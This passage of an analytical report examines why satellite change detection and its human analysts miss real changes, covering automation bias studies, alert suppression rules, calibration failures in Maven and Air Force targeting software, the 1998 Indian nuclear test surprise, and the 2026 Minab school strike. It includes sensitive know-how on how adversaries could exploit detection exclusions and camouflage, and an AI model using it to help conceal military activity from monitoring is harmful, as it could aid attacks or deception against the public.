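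The analysts found fewer targets with cues that were right 33% of the time than they did without help. That precision is still more than twice that of the strict threshold in the million-tile example, so an agency should expect its analysts to overlook some of the real changes that the software flags. It could not respond by switching its alerts off, because nobody can search a million tiles by eye the way these analysts searched an image with 18 objects.

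The second experiment shows automation bias more directly. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, gave 25 analysts 72 images each and asked them to inspect every vehicle. The cues marked 80% of the targets, and 80% of the cues were correct. The results exclude five analysts who knew too little about radar targets. The other 20 marked 84% of the correctly cued targets and accepted about 40% of the false cues.

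Participants marked about 79% of all targets, which implies that they found only about 59% of those without a cue. The obvious explanation for the 25-point gap between cued and uncued targets is that participants took the absence of a cue to mean there was no target. The study can't confirm this, because it had no condition without cues and the uncued targets might have been harder to recognise.

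Nine analysts repeated a short version of the task while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked longer at cued vehicles. Despite their instructions, they never examined about 6% of the vehicles, and they returned to others that they had already rejected. Some scanned the image systematically and others almost at random. These analysts had unlimited time and at most 18 vehicles to check, so an analyst under time pressure would probably skip more.

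*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports an American experiment in which 12 observers viewed 180 radar images, each containing a mobile missile launcher. They saw each image once with four cue boxes and once without. On average, the boxes made the observers more confident in their answers but did not change their accuracy or speed. When all four boxes were wrong, the observers did worse than with no boxes.

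See and colleagues also cite a 1986 study by Jauer and others that varied the number of false alarms per radar image. Without software, people designated the right target 67% of the time. With software, they did so 93% of the time when it raised no false alarms and 90% when it raised one per image. At three per image, the figure was back to 67%, so the software no longer helped. The number of false alarms that cancels the benefit would be different for other images.

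Only one of these analyst experiments used change detection images. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues at Sandia showed people a radar image next to a coherence image of the same scene for up to 45 seconds. Ten of the 20 pairs contained a target of the kind the analysts look for in their daily work.

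| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 radar analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 seconds |
| 8 radar engineers and others who use such images | 70.0% | 14.5 seconds |
| 8 novices | 56.9% | 22.4 seconds |

Half of the pairs contained a target, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The analysts were wrong about a quarter of the time. They were much faster than the engineers, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. They had no alerts, so the experiment measured their skill and did not test for alert fatigue or automation bias.

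The two Haifa experiments and the Sandia one tested 45 analysts in total, or fewer if some of the Israeli analysts took part twice. Targets were not rare in any of the three experiments, and none followed analysts through weeks of false alerts. Other studies may exist, and some are probably classified. Analysts are hard to study partly because they flick through stacks of images, and eye trackers are not designed to record which part of which image someone is looking at.

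Research on military decisions more generally does not fill the gap. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-trust it, while those with none were slightly averse to it. But the participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot show how trained officers would behave.

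### Rules that silence alerts

Organisations that receive too many false alerts often set the software to suppress some of them. Suppose a contractor's trucks use a gravel lot for months and trigger an alert every morning. An analyst sensibly adds a rule that suppresses alerts about vehicles on the lot, which saves ten minutes a day. The contractor leaves in October, but nobody removes the rule. In December, fourteen army trucks park on the lot and the detector gives them a high score, but the rule suppresses the alert.

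Military agencies don't publish their suppression rules, so outsiders can't count them. Computer security allows a comparison, because many organisations share detection rules in a public repository called SigmaHQ. Each rule describes a suspicious event in a computer's logs, and an exclusion makes the rule ignore that event under certain conditions. The pressure to add exclusions is strong. At one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of alerts were real attacks and 49% correctly described activity that had a legitimate business reason.

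In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) followed nine years of changes to these rules. People added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An exclusion had about an 87% chance of still being in force three years after it was added. Software produced these counts by comparing successive versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the additions he could judge were genuine, so the true number of additions is probably nearer 1,360. The ratio of additions to withdrawals should be more reliable than either count.

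People had not concentrated their reviews where a mistake would do the most harm. Some exclusions applied to the only rule in the repository that covered a particular attack technique. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 were still in force. Such exclusions lasted about as long as exclusions on rules for techniques that other rules also covered.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U offer a plausible reason. Analysts usually review a rule because it has sent an alert. An exclusion stops the alerts, so analysts are no longer reminded to check whether it still makes sense. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing, since half of all withdrawals came within six months and hardly any after two years. On the gravel lot, the rule would also hide the evidence that the contractor had left, because the queue looks the same whether the lot is empty or its alerts are suppressed.

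The exclusions in one rule, for example, became broader over time. The rule alerts when a program loads a component that manages backup copies. Ordinary backup software does this, and so does ransomware shortly before it encrypts a computer's files. For fifteen months, people excluded individual programs by name. In October 2022 they excluded everything in Windows' standard program folders and, in a comment, asked users to replace this with the specific programs they ran. Three and a half years later the broad exclusion was still there, and everyone who copied the rule copied the exclusion with it.

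An adversary can exploit such gaps. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% would also apply to a malicious program that had no special privileges but used the right file name. The equivalent in imagery would be to park military trucks among a contractor's, or inside a building site that the system ignores. An adversary would have to guess which places a secret system excludes, but a large building site that triggers many alerts is a reasonable guess.

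Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U propose that each exclusion carry a review date, and that the software warn people when they narrow the only rule covering a technique. They suggest first reviewing exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, which make up about 12% of those based on file names and locations. The study tested none of these proposals, and review dates would add work. For the gravel lot, though, a rule limited to the contractor's working hours and the length of his contract would have been only slightly harder to write, and it would have expired before the army trucks came.

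### Graded alerts, breaks and feedback

Software can grade doubtful alerts instead of suppressing them. Suppose it divides the strict threshold's 116 alerts into 20 marked "likely", of which 12 are real, and 96 marked "possible", of which 4 are real. Analysts will probably respond quickly to the "likely" alerts, since 60% of them are correct. Grading therefore protects most of the real changes from alert fatigue, but it concentrates the fatigue on the "possible" alerts, 96% of which are false. If analysts treat these as the Israeli analysts treated poor cues, they will overlook some of the four real changes even when they open the alerts.

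Setter and colleagues recommended showing a confidence figure for every alert because their analysts adjusted to the reliability they were told. If real targets get higher figures than false alarms, analysts would accept more real targets without accepting more false alarms. But the experiment gave one figure for a whole block of images, so it did not test this. The benefit also depends on accurate figures, since an analyst who believes an inflated figure will be misled more than one who sees no figure. In See and colleagues' experiment, even plain boxes raised participants' confidence without improving their accuracy.

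Extra reference material is a less promising aid. In the 2008 Haifa experiment, analysts could open a window with photographs, radar images and sketches of each vehicle. They marked 78% to 80% of targets with or without it. Setter and colleagues report that the window seemed to slow analysts down, but the response times in their table show no delay. A simpler change, letting analysts mark the vehicles they have rejected, might help more. In the experiment they could mark only targets. The researchers suggest a second colour for rejected vehicles, so that nobody skips a vehicle or checks it twice, but they did not test this.

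The best evidence for rotation, in which analysts swap tasks or take breaks at set times, comes from research on long watches. Mackworth found that alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented the decline in detection. Breaks may also help with rare targets if most misses come from mind-wandering. But a rested analyst still faces a queue in which almost every alert is false. Rotating analysts between sites also sacrifices local knowledge, since an analyst who has watched one base for months knows which lots are usually empty.

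Some direct evidence supports giving people feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forced slower responses and pairs of people who searched together. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people after each trial whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials but also raised more false alarms.

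That trade-off may suit an agency watching for an attack better than it suits a mapmaker. To copy the method, an agency could mix old image pairs with known changes into the queue and tell analysts immediately how they did, as long as it kept the planted changes out of the official record. Whether this would work over months with trained analysts is unknown.

Analysts get little feedback of this kind in ordinary work. An analyst who rejects an alert about the trucks may never learn that they were real, and someone else may open the next image of the lot. Incentives can't fully replace that feedback. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, but the Israeli analysts in the 2008 experiment competed for the highest score and still accepted two in five of the false cues.

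## Why real changes are missed

Tired or overly trusting analysts miss some of the changes that reach their queue, but many changes never reach it. Suppose 100 relevant changes occur in a month across the area an agency monitors. The table shows what happens to them in a hypothetical system.

| Where the system loses the change | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No satellite took an image while it was there | 15 | 85 |
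| Cloud or the viewing angle hid it | 20 | 65 |
| It was too small for the sensor | 10 | 55 |
| The baseline had already absorbed it | 5 | 50 |
| The training images contained nothing like it | 6 | 44 |
| Its score fell just below the threshold | 4 | 40 |

Suppose that 100 changes take place and a detector has a fair chance of finding 50 of them. If it flags 40, its developer can truthfully report a recall of 80%, but the agency using it gets alerts about only 40% of the changes. The real proportions depend on the weather, the sensor and the target. Recall measured on test images usually leaves out changes that no image shows, because people have to see a change before they can label it.

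### Changes that the comparison can't show

If a satellite photographs the gravel lot every three days and the trucks stay for one day, the chance of catching them is one in three. Trucks that stay for six days will be there for two passes. But if cloud covers the lot on 60% of days and the weather on one date doesn't affect the other, both images will be useless 36% of the time. Cloudy spells tend to last, so the real figure is probably higher. Dust can also make images useless. The news agency AP (1998) reported that sandstorms could block the view of the American optical satellites watching India's nuclear test site in May 1998.

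The viewing angle can hide a change even on a clear day. A building ten metres tall, photographed at 45 degrees from the vertical, hides the ten metres of ground behind it, enough room for a row of trucks. A new angle can also make an unchanged object look different. In December 1995, American officials noticed that cables at the Indian test site seemed to have changed shape. Declassified e-mails that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the government's photo interpreters weren't sure whether somebody had moved the cables or the satellite had photographed them from another direction.

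Small objects can be missed because a pixel averages the brightness of everything inside it. A truck eight metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 20 square metres, or 80 pixels in a half-metre image. In an image with ten-metre pixels, it fills at most a fifth of one pixel. If the truck has a brightness of 80 and the gravel around it 120, its arrival darkens that pixel by at most 8. This is less than the change of 18 that haze caused in the unchanged roof in the earlier example.

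Software can miss a slow change even when every image is sharp. Suppose a depot gains two vehicles a week, and the software sends an alert only if the count has risen by five or more since the previous week. After ten weeks the depot holds 20 more vehicles, but the software has sent no alerts. Comparing each count with a fixed baseline from the start of the period would have triggered an alert in the third week. However, a fixed baseline goes out of date as the seasons change, which causes more false alerts. Running both comparisons catches more real changes but gives reviewers more alerts to check.

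The system also misses a few real changes because they score below the alert threshold. Unless the operator stores the scores, nobody can later tell a tile that scored just below the threshold from one that shows empty ground.

### Why a miss leaves no trace

When an analyst reviews a false alarm and rejects it, the rejection becomes a record of the system's mistake. A missed change produces no alert, and its log entry looks like those for tiles where nothing changed. The agency learns of the miss only if another source reports the change, someone notices it in a later image, or the event it pointed to takes place.

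An agency can calculate precision from its own alert queue, but not recall, because the queue doesn't include the changes the system missed. Sixteen real alerts in a day mean a recall of 80% if 20 relevant changes occurred and 27% if 60 did.

This imbalance can distort decisions about the alert threshold and weaken retraining. An operator who raises the threshold will notice that there are fewer false alerts, but not that the system now misses more real changes. NGA wants its analysts to give its models more feedback. If most of that feedback is verdicts on alerts, the models will learn which alerts to withhold but very little about the changes they never flagged.

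When there are only a few images, people can find what the software missed by searching the images themselves. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in which software scanned satellite images, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. The soldiers were studying the same images closely, so they had some chance of spotting a tank the software had overlooked.

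### Unfamiliar images

A network learns to separate trucks from gravel in its training images. When the images it processes in use look different, a problem known as distribution shift, the same weights may no longer separate the two. In the earlier two-feature example, the trucks' arrival raised the "box-shaped object" feature from 0.1 to 0.8. Snow softens a truck's outline, so the same arrival might raise the feature only to 0.3. A person might still recognise the trucks, but their change score could fall below the threshold.

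Reports on Project Maven's early models, which are now years old, differ on how well they worked. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that within a week of the start of combat trials, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. The two accounts may measure different things, since "accuracy" could mean several quantities, but a commander who had relied on the 80% figure would have been badly misled.

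*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly on snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A damaged tank is awkward for a warning system because an analyst may need to know both that the tank is there and that it no longer works.

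The usual remedy is to collect images of the new conditions, label them and retrain the algorithm. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to the same review. Collecting that many is feasible for snow, which falls every winter, but much harder for a weapon that an adversary has rarely displayed.

### Maven compared with soldiers

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with people in early 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to the Kyiv Independent's report on the comparison, *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow.

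In March 2026 Military Times gave a vaguer version of these numbers. It credited them to Pentagon data, but referred to "objects" instead of tanks, and reported a fall below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility generally, not just in snow. The version about tanks and snow is probably closer to the original, because a later retelling is more likely to lose a detail than to invent one.

Neither account gives the number of images or explains whether "correctly identify" refers to recall, precision or something else. Both also omit the soldiers' score in snow. If the soldiers did much worse there too, some of the fall in the software's score reflects the difficulty of the images and not a particular weakness of the software.

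If the figures describe recall, snow would cut the number of tanks detected out of 100 from 60 to 30. An analyst would see much the same thing if half the tanks had left.

A detector that is less accurate than a soldier can still find more tanks because it can search more images. In a paper on military autonomy, the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point writes that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. Suppose that tanks are spread evenly over a large set of images and soldiers have time to search 1% of them. With 84% recall, the soldiers would find fewer than one tank in a hundred. Software that searches every image would find 30 in a hundred even in snow, where its recall was lowest, though it may also raise many false alerts. The 2024 figures are therefore a reason to doubt that images without alerts contain no tanks, but not a reason to stop using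 the software.

The 2024 figures are also more than two years old, and the models have probably improved since then. NGA's page on GEOINT AI lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among Maven's objectives but gives no number. Military Times was still using the 2024 figures this year.

### Confidently wrong

A model that does badly on unfamiliar images is more dangerous if its confidence stays high, as it apparently did in a test that the US Air Force described in 2021. Defense One first reported the case in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* summarised it on 13 December 2021.

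Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said that an experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, and then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but had a confidence of 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

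This is one official's rounded recollection of a test, without a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the poor result. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One had described only an experiment. Still, the result fits a known weakness. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that programs become brittle in this way when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get. Some developers add artificial images, which help only as far as they resemble real ones.

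The mismatch between 90% and 25% is a failure of calibration, meaning that the system's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 alerts it marks 90% confident will be real, give or take a few by chance. If an alert system performed like the Air Force program, about 25 would be real and 75 false.

A system can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it gives each of 100 alerts a 90% chance of being real, and 90 turn out to be real. Of the 80 alerts from clear images, 76 (95%) are real, but of the 20 from snowy images, only 14 (70%) are. An agency therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of terrain, season and sensor.

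For missed changes, low scores matter more than high ones. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 snowy tiles a 0.1% probability of change, too low to raise an alert. If the network is calibrated, about ten of those tiles contain a change. If it performs badly in snow, the number might be 100, and analysts would not be alerted to any of them. Analysts can check high scores, such as 90%, by counting how many of their alerts show real changes, but checking the 0.1% scores requires someone to open tiles that raised no alert.

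A well-calibrated detector can still miss every real change. In the million-tile example, software that gave every tile the base rate of 0.002% as its probability of change would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish the changed tiles from the rest.

### Changes that someone wants to hide

An adversary, unlike bad weather, can adapt to the detector. Concealment lowers recall, while decoys lower precision and use up analysts' time, which can lead to further misses. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. He thought it worked better against large offensives, in which targets are in the open. He was talking about drones at the front, but camouflage poses a similar difficulty for satellites, though they face different conditions.

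Concealment also makes past examples less useful. Images of an adversary's earlier preparations are the natural training material for a detector, but they show what the adversary did before it knew what the satellites could see. Once it finds out, it can change its behaviour, as India did between 1995 and 1998.

### India's nuclear tests in 1998

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, which surprised American intelligence. In late 1995, US satellites detected preparations for another test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to a senior Indian official, and India held off. It tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the United States had no warning.

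No automated change detector appears in the public accounts of the failure. People compared the images and missed the change at several of the points where software can miss one today.

Pokhran, India's nuclear test site, had ample satellite coverage. The trade magazine Geospatial World puts the interval between photographs at six to 24 hours. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, says the agencies examined activity there regularly but not constantly. Images of the preparations existed, so the issue is when anyone looked at them.

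Two accounts of how the CIA missed India's 1998 nuclear tests, both drawn from the Washington Post, disagree. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, from the week of the tests, reported that a satellite had recorded clear evidence at midnight on Sunday, six hours before the explosions. Earlier images had shown nothing unusual, so the analysts responsible were off duty and did not see the pictures until they came to work on Monday. Two weeks later, Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) reported that a satellite had recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, an analyst saw an image of fences coming down and raised the alarm, but experienced officers did not arrive to review it until nearly five hours later, after India had announced the tests.

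The later version probably drew on more reporting. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes an analyst who noticed suspicious activity and was waiting for a review, though it places the discovery six hours before the tests. In either account, the satellite captured the activity in time for a warning, but none was given because no one had opened the image or because the analyst was still waiting for a review.

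George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave the retired admiral David Jeremiah ten days to investigate. Jeremiah's report remained secret, but the CIA (1998) released a transcript of the news conference where he explained his conclusions. He said that intelligence officers and policymakers shared the assumption that India's new government, led by the Hindu nationalist BJP, would behave as Western politicians do and not keep its campaign promise on nuclear weapons at such economic cost.

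Jeremiah also found that the agencies collected far more images than people could read, so a great deal ended up "on the cutting room floor". One analyst was regularly assigned to the site. Jeremiah wanted more analysts, better training and tools for getting through the data faster. He also called for outside experts to challenge the prevailing view, closer coordination between the agencies' collection systems, and higher priority for weapons programmes outside the so-called rogue states. According to Best, one reason the imbalance persists is that officials find it easier to justify an expensive system that collects data than to justify the people who would read it.

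Earlier activity at Pokhran also made the test preparations harder to recognize. Jeremiah said that the site had been active through much of the 1990s and that it was hard to judge how unusual the last few days before the test were. Bulldozers that would have stood out at an empty site resembled years of earlier work at Pokhran that had ended without a test. India had also carefully avoided the signs that revealed its preparations in 1995. Jeremiah said the surprise was "about equal" parts intelligence failure and Indian success.

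His team had the advantage of hindsight. Ten analysts spent about five days, some 50 working days in total, going back over everything available on the area, and found signs that something might be going on. Their review shows that the images contained evidence, but not that one analyst with other images to read should have recognised it.

*U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) calls the official explanations for the failures to anticipate India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". According to the Wilson Center, the review of the 1974 failure found that analysts had requested satellite photographs but then failed to ask the photo interpreters to examine them. One recommendation at the time was to ensure that interpreters examined the images analysts had requested.

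Modern change detection would probably have helped with part of this. Software that compared each image on arrival could have flagged the midnight picture within minutes, even if no analyst was at her desk. It might not have flagged the bulldozers of 8 May, because a baseline built from three years of activity at Pokhran would have made them look normal. Someone on duty would still have needed the experience to judge a midnight alert and the authority to wake a policymaker. Asked whether better intelligence could have averted the tests, Jeremiah said that in his personal opinion it could not.

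## How a noticed change failed to reach the target database at Minab

In India in 1998, nobody read the satellite images and acted on them in time. In the Minab case, an American analyst noticed from images that a military site in the southern Iranian town had changed, but nobody corrected the official record. About seven years later, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the site, which had become the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school.

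The main public accounts don't mention any change detection software at the site. A person noticed the change, and the failure came afterwards, so a better detector would not have fixed it.

Most information about the American side comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran two of Bloomberg's articles, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June 2026 and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* later that year. The table lists the events in order, with the kind of evidence for each.

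| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from a Revolutionary Guard compound | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings are visible | A satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
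| After 2019 | People review the building several more times without correcting the record | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| Late February 2026 | The site appears among the recommended targets for the first day | Unnamed people involved in the investigation |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Missile fragments and several news investigations |

### Responsibility and the number of dead

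The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Vision of Humanity's *how ai is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* notes that investigations by the BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times concluded that US forces were probably responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

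Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) gives 157 as a minimum, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, with at least 95 people wounded. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (ABC News, 2026) reports more than 165 deaths. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*, from the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV, 2026), reports 168. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170, and Defense One (2026) gives 175.

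Bloomberg lowered its figure from "nearly 200" in June to more than 150 in a later article, which counted at least 123 children. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives the highest exact count, 168 students and 14 teachers, but may have mistaken the Iranian total for the number of students. The lower totals probably deserve more weight, since the UN mission examined the strike itself and Bloomberg revised its figure downwards.

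### A remark in an unlinked tool

The school stood on land that had once been part of the compound, but US records still listed the whole site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. The analyst noticed the changes while reviewing information about potential future targets, so the remark was directly relevant to whether the site was still a valid target.

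It is uncertain how clear the remark was. Bloomberg's sources described it as a note about changes at the site, while The New York Times reported that an analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. A note that mentioned only a new wall and entrance would have reported the change correctly, but a colleague might have read it as routine building work. Anyone responsible for targets would have found it much harder to ignore a note saying the building was probably now a school, if they had seen it.

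More troubling, reviewers later looked at the same building several more times and the target record stayed as it was. It is unclear from the public accounts whether those reviewers knew of the 2019 remark, or whether they recognised the school themselves and also noted it somewhere other than the target record.

Outdated intelligence, which officials have blamed, is an incomplete explanation. According to the Times, targeting staff used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. In February 2026, that imagery would have dated from about 2019, when the walls had stood for two years and the play markings were already visible. If both reports are right, even the old imagery contained evidence that the record was wrong. New imagery would have given staff another chance to notice, but someone would still have needed to compare it with the record and be able to change the record.

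### MIDB and MARS

The official record is in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. It holds information on foreign installations, forces and population centres, as well as all American target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A single correction there could therefore have started the process of moving the school from a target list to a no-strike list.

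In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs." Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), will automate more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the full switch to MARS is years behind schedule. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, two months after the strike, and kept MIDB as the authoritative source, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the nonpublic document.

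The doctrine also states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems that staff use to identify targets. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the official database, and that the problem continues. More automation inside MARS will not help if analysts' remarks never reach it.

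Suppose that 100 sites on a target list are no longer military. Software flags 80 of them, analysts confirm 70, and someone corrects 10 records. Planners who open the database still see the other 90 listed as valid targets. Raising the detector's recall from 80% to 95% would increase the number of corrections only to about 12 if the later steps kept the same success rates, while correcting the record for every confirmed change would increase it to 70. At Minab nobody corrected the record, so the analyst's skill made no difference to the planners.

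Stale records are an old problem. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria, where the United States had little experience of fighting, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies began updating several thousand targets there. Updating the critical information took more than a year, which is probably longer than an agency would have if it waited until a war was close to check its records.

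### What staff expected of Maven

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), commanders produce attack options that depend on a database of possible targets. The Minab site entered Maven along with many others, still labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site eventually became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

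Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials who described the investigation. The officials did not explain why, but Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data on one display, which may have given the impression that it also checked them against each other. Staff who believed this would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, a form of automation bias.

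A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding errors in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

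The company and the officials could both be right, because software can work as designed while its users count on a check that it doesn't perform. Palantir's answer covers its obligations, but not whether anyone had plainly told Centcom's staff that Maven would not look for outdated records. Several former senior military officials who now work for Palantir have high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running, so they had an opportunity to tell the staff.

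The reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school, and the software was working with a record that was already wrong, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes. EconoTimes summarised Bloomberg's report as saying that Maven recommended the site, but Bloomberg's wording leaves unclear how much of the recommendation came from the software and how much from the people using it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in the first weeks of the war that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Neither statement shows what the person who approved this strike saw or checked, because Cooper was describing a general rule and Petraeus a belief.

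### A short schedule and missing checks

The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming attack, which officials told Bloomberg shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

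Analysts could still have looked quickly at a recent image of every target. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. A thorough check of two hours each would take 50 analysts a 40-hour week, which is a lot but not obviously too much for a military preparing for a major war. The burden would have depended on how many analysts Centcom had and how many of them had other urgent work. The record had been wrong for about nine years by then, so the short schedule did not cause the error, though it removed a last chance to correct it.

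Target vetting is the step intended to catch such errors. Officials check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, including new images and any disagreement about what the target is. The doctrine makes this an "optional process" that a commander may start after the staff have assembled a target list. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times, Centcom vetted targets before the attack on Iran. This vetting either left out the Minab site or covered it and did not prevent the strike. Vetters who consulted only the official database would have found no disagreement, because the analyst's remark was in another system.

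The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked specifically for civilians. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation teams. These teams map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staffing fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

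Officials involved in the investigation said no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. It is less certain that a review would have saved this school, and Bloomberg's account leaves the question open. But a reviewer would at least have had the job of asking who used the site, and the school operated openly.

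### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, looking for reasons to disqualify the target and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. Some Centcom staff had believed Maven was already doing something close to this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

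Centcom has reportedly tightened its procedures too. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a Jewish news site's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven, more use of publicly available data on civilian activity, and stricter rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* relays the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's summary of the same Bloomberg report, and adds that some officials and experts privately think the chance of another such strike is still high. Because both articles derive from Bloomberg's report, they do not confirm each other, and the changes still need confirmation from Centcom or from an established outlet with its own sources.

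If the summaries are accurate, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Suppose it flags a clinic that the records list as a barracks, and the staff remove the clinic from that week's target list. Unless someone also corrects the entry in MIDB, the next planner to draw up a list will again see the site listed as a barracks.

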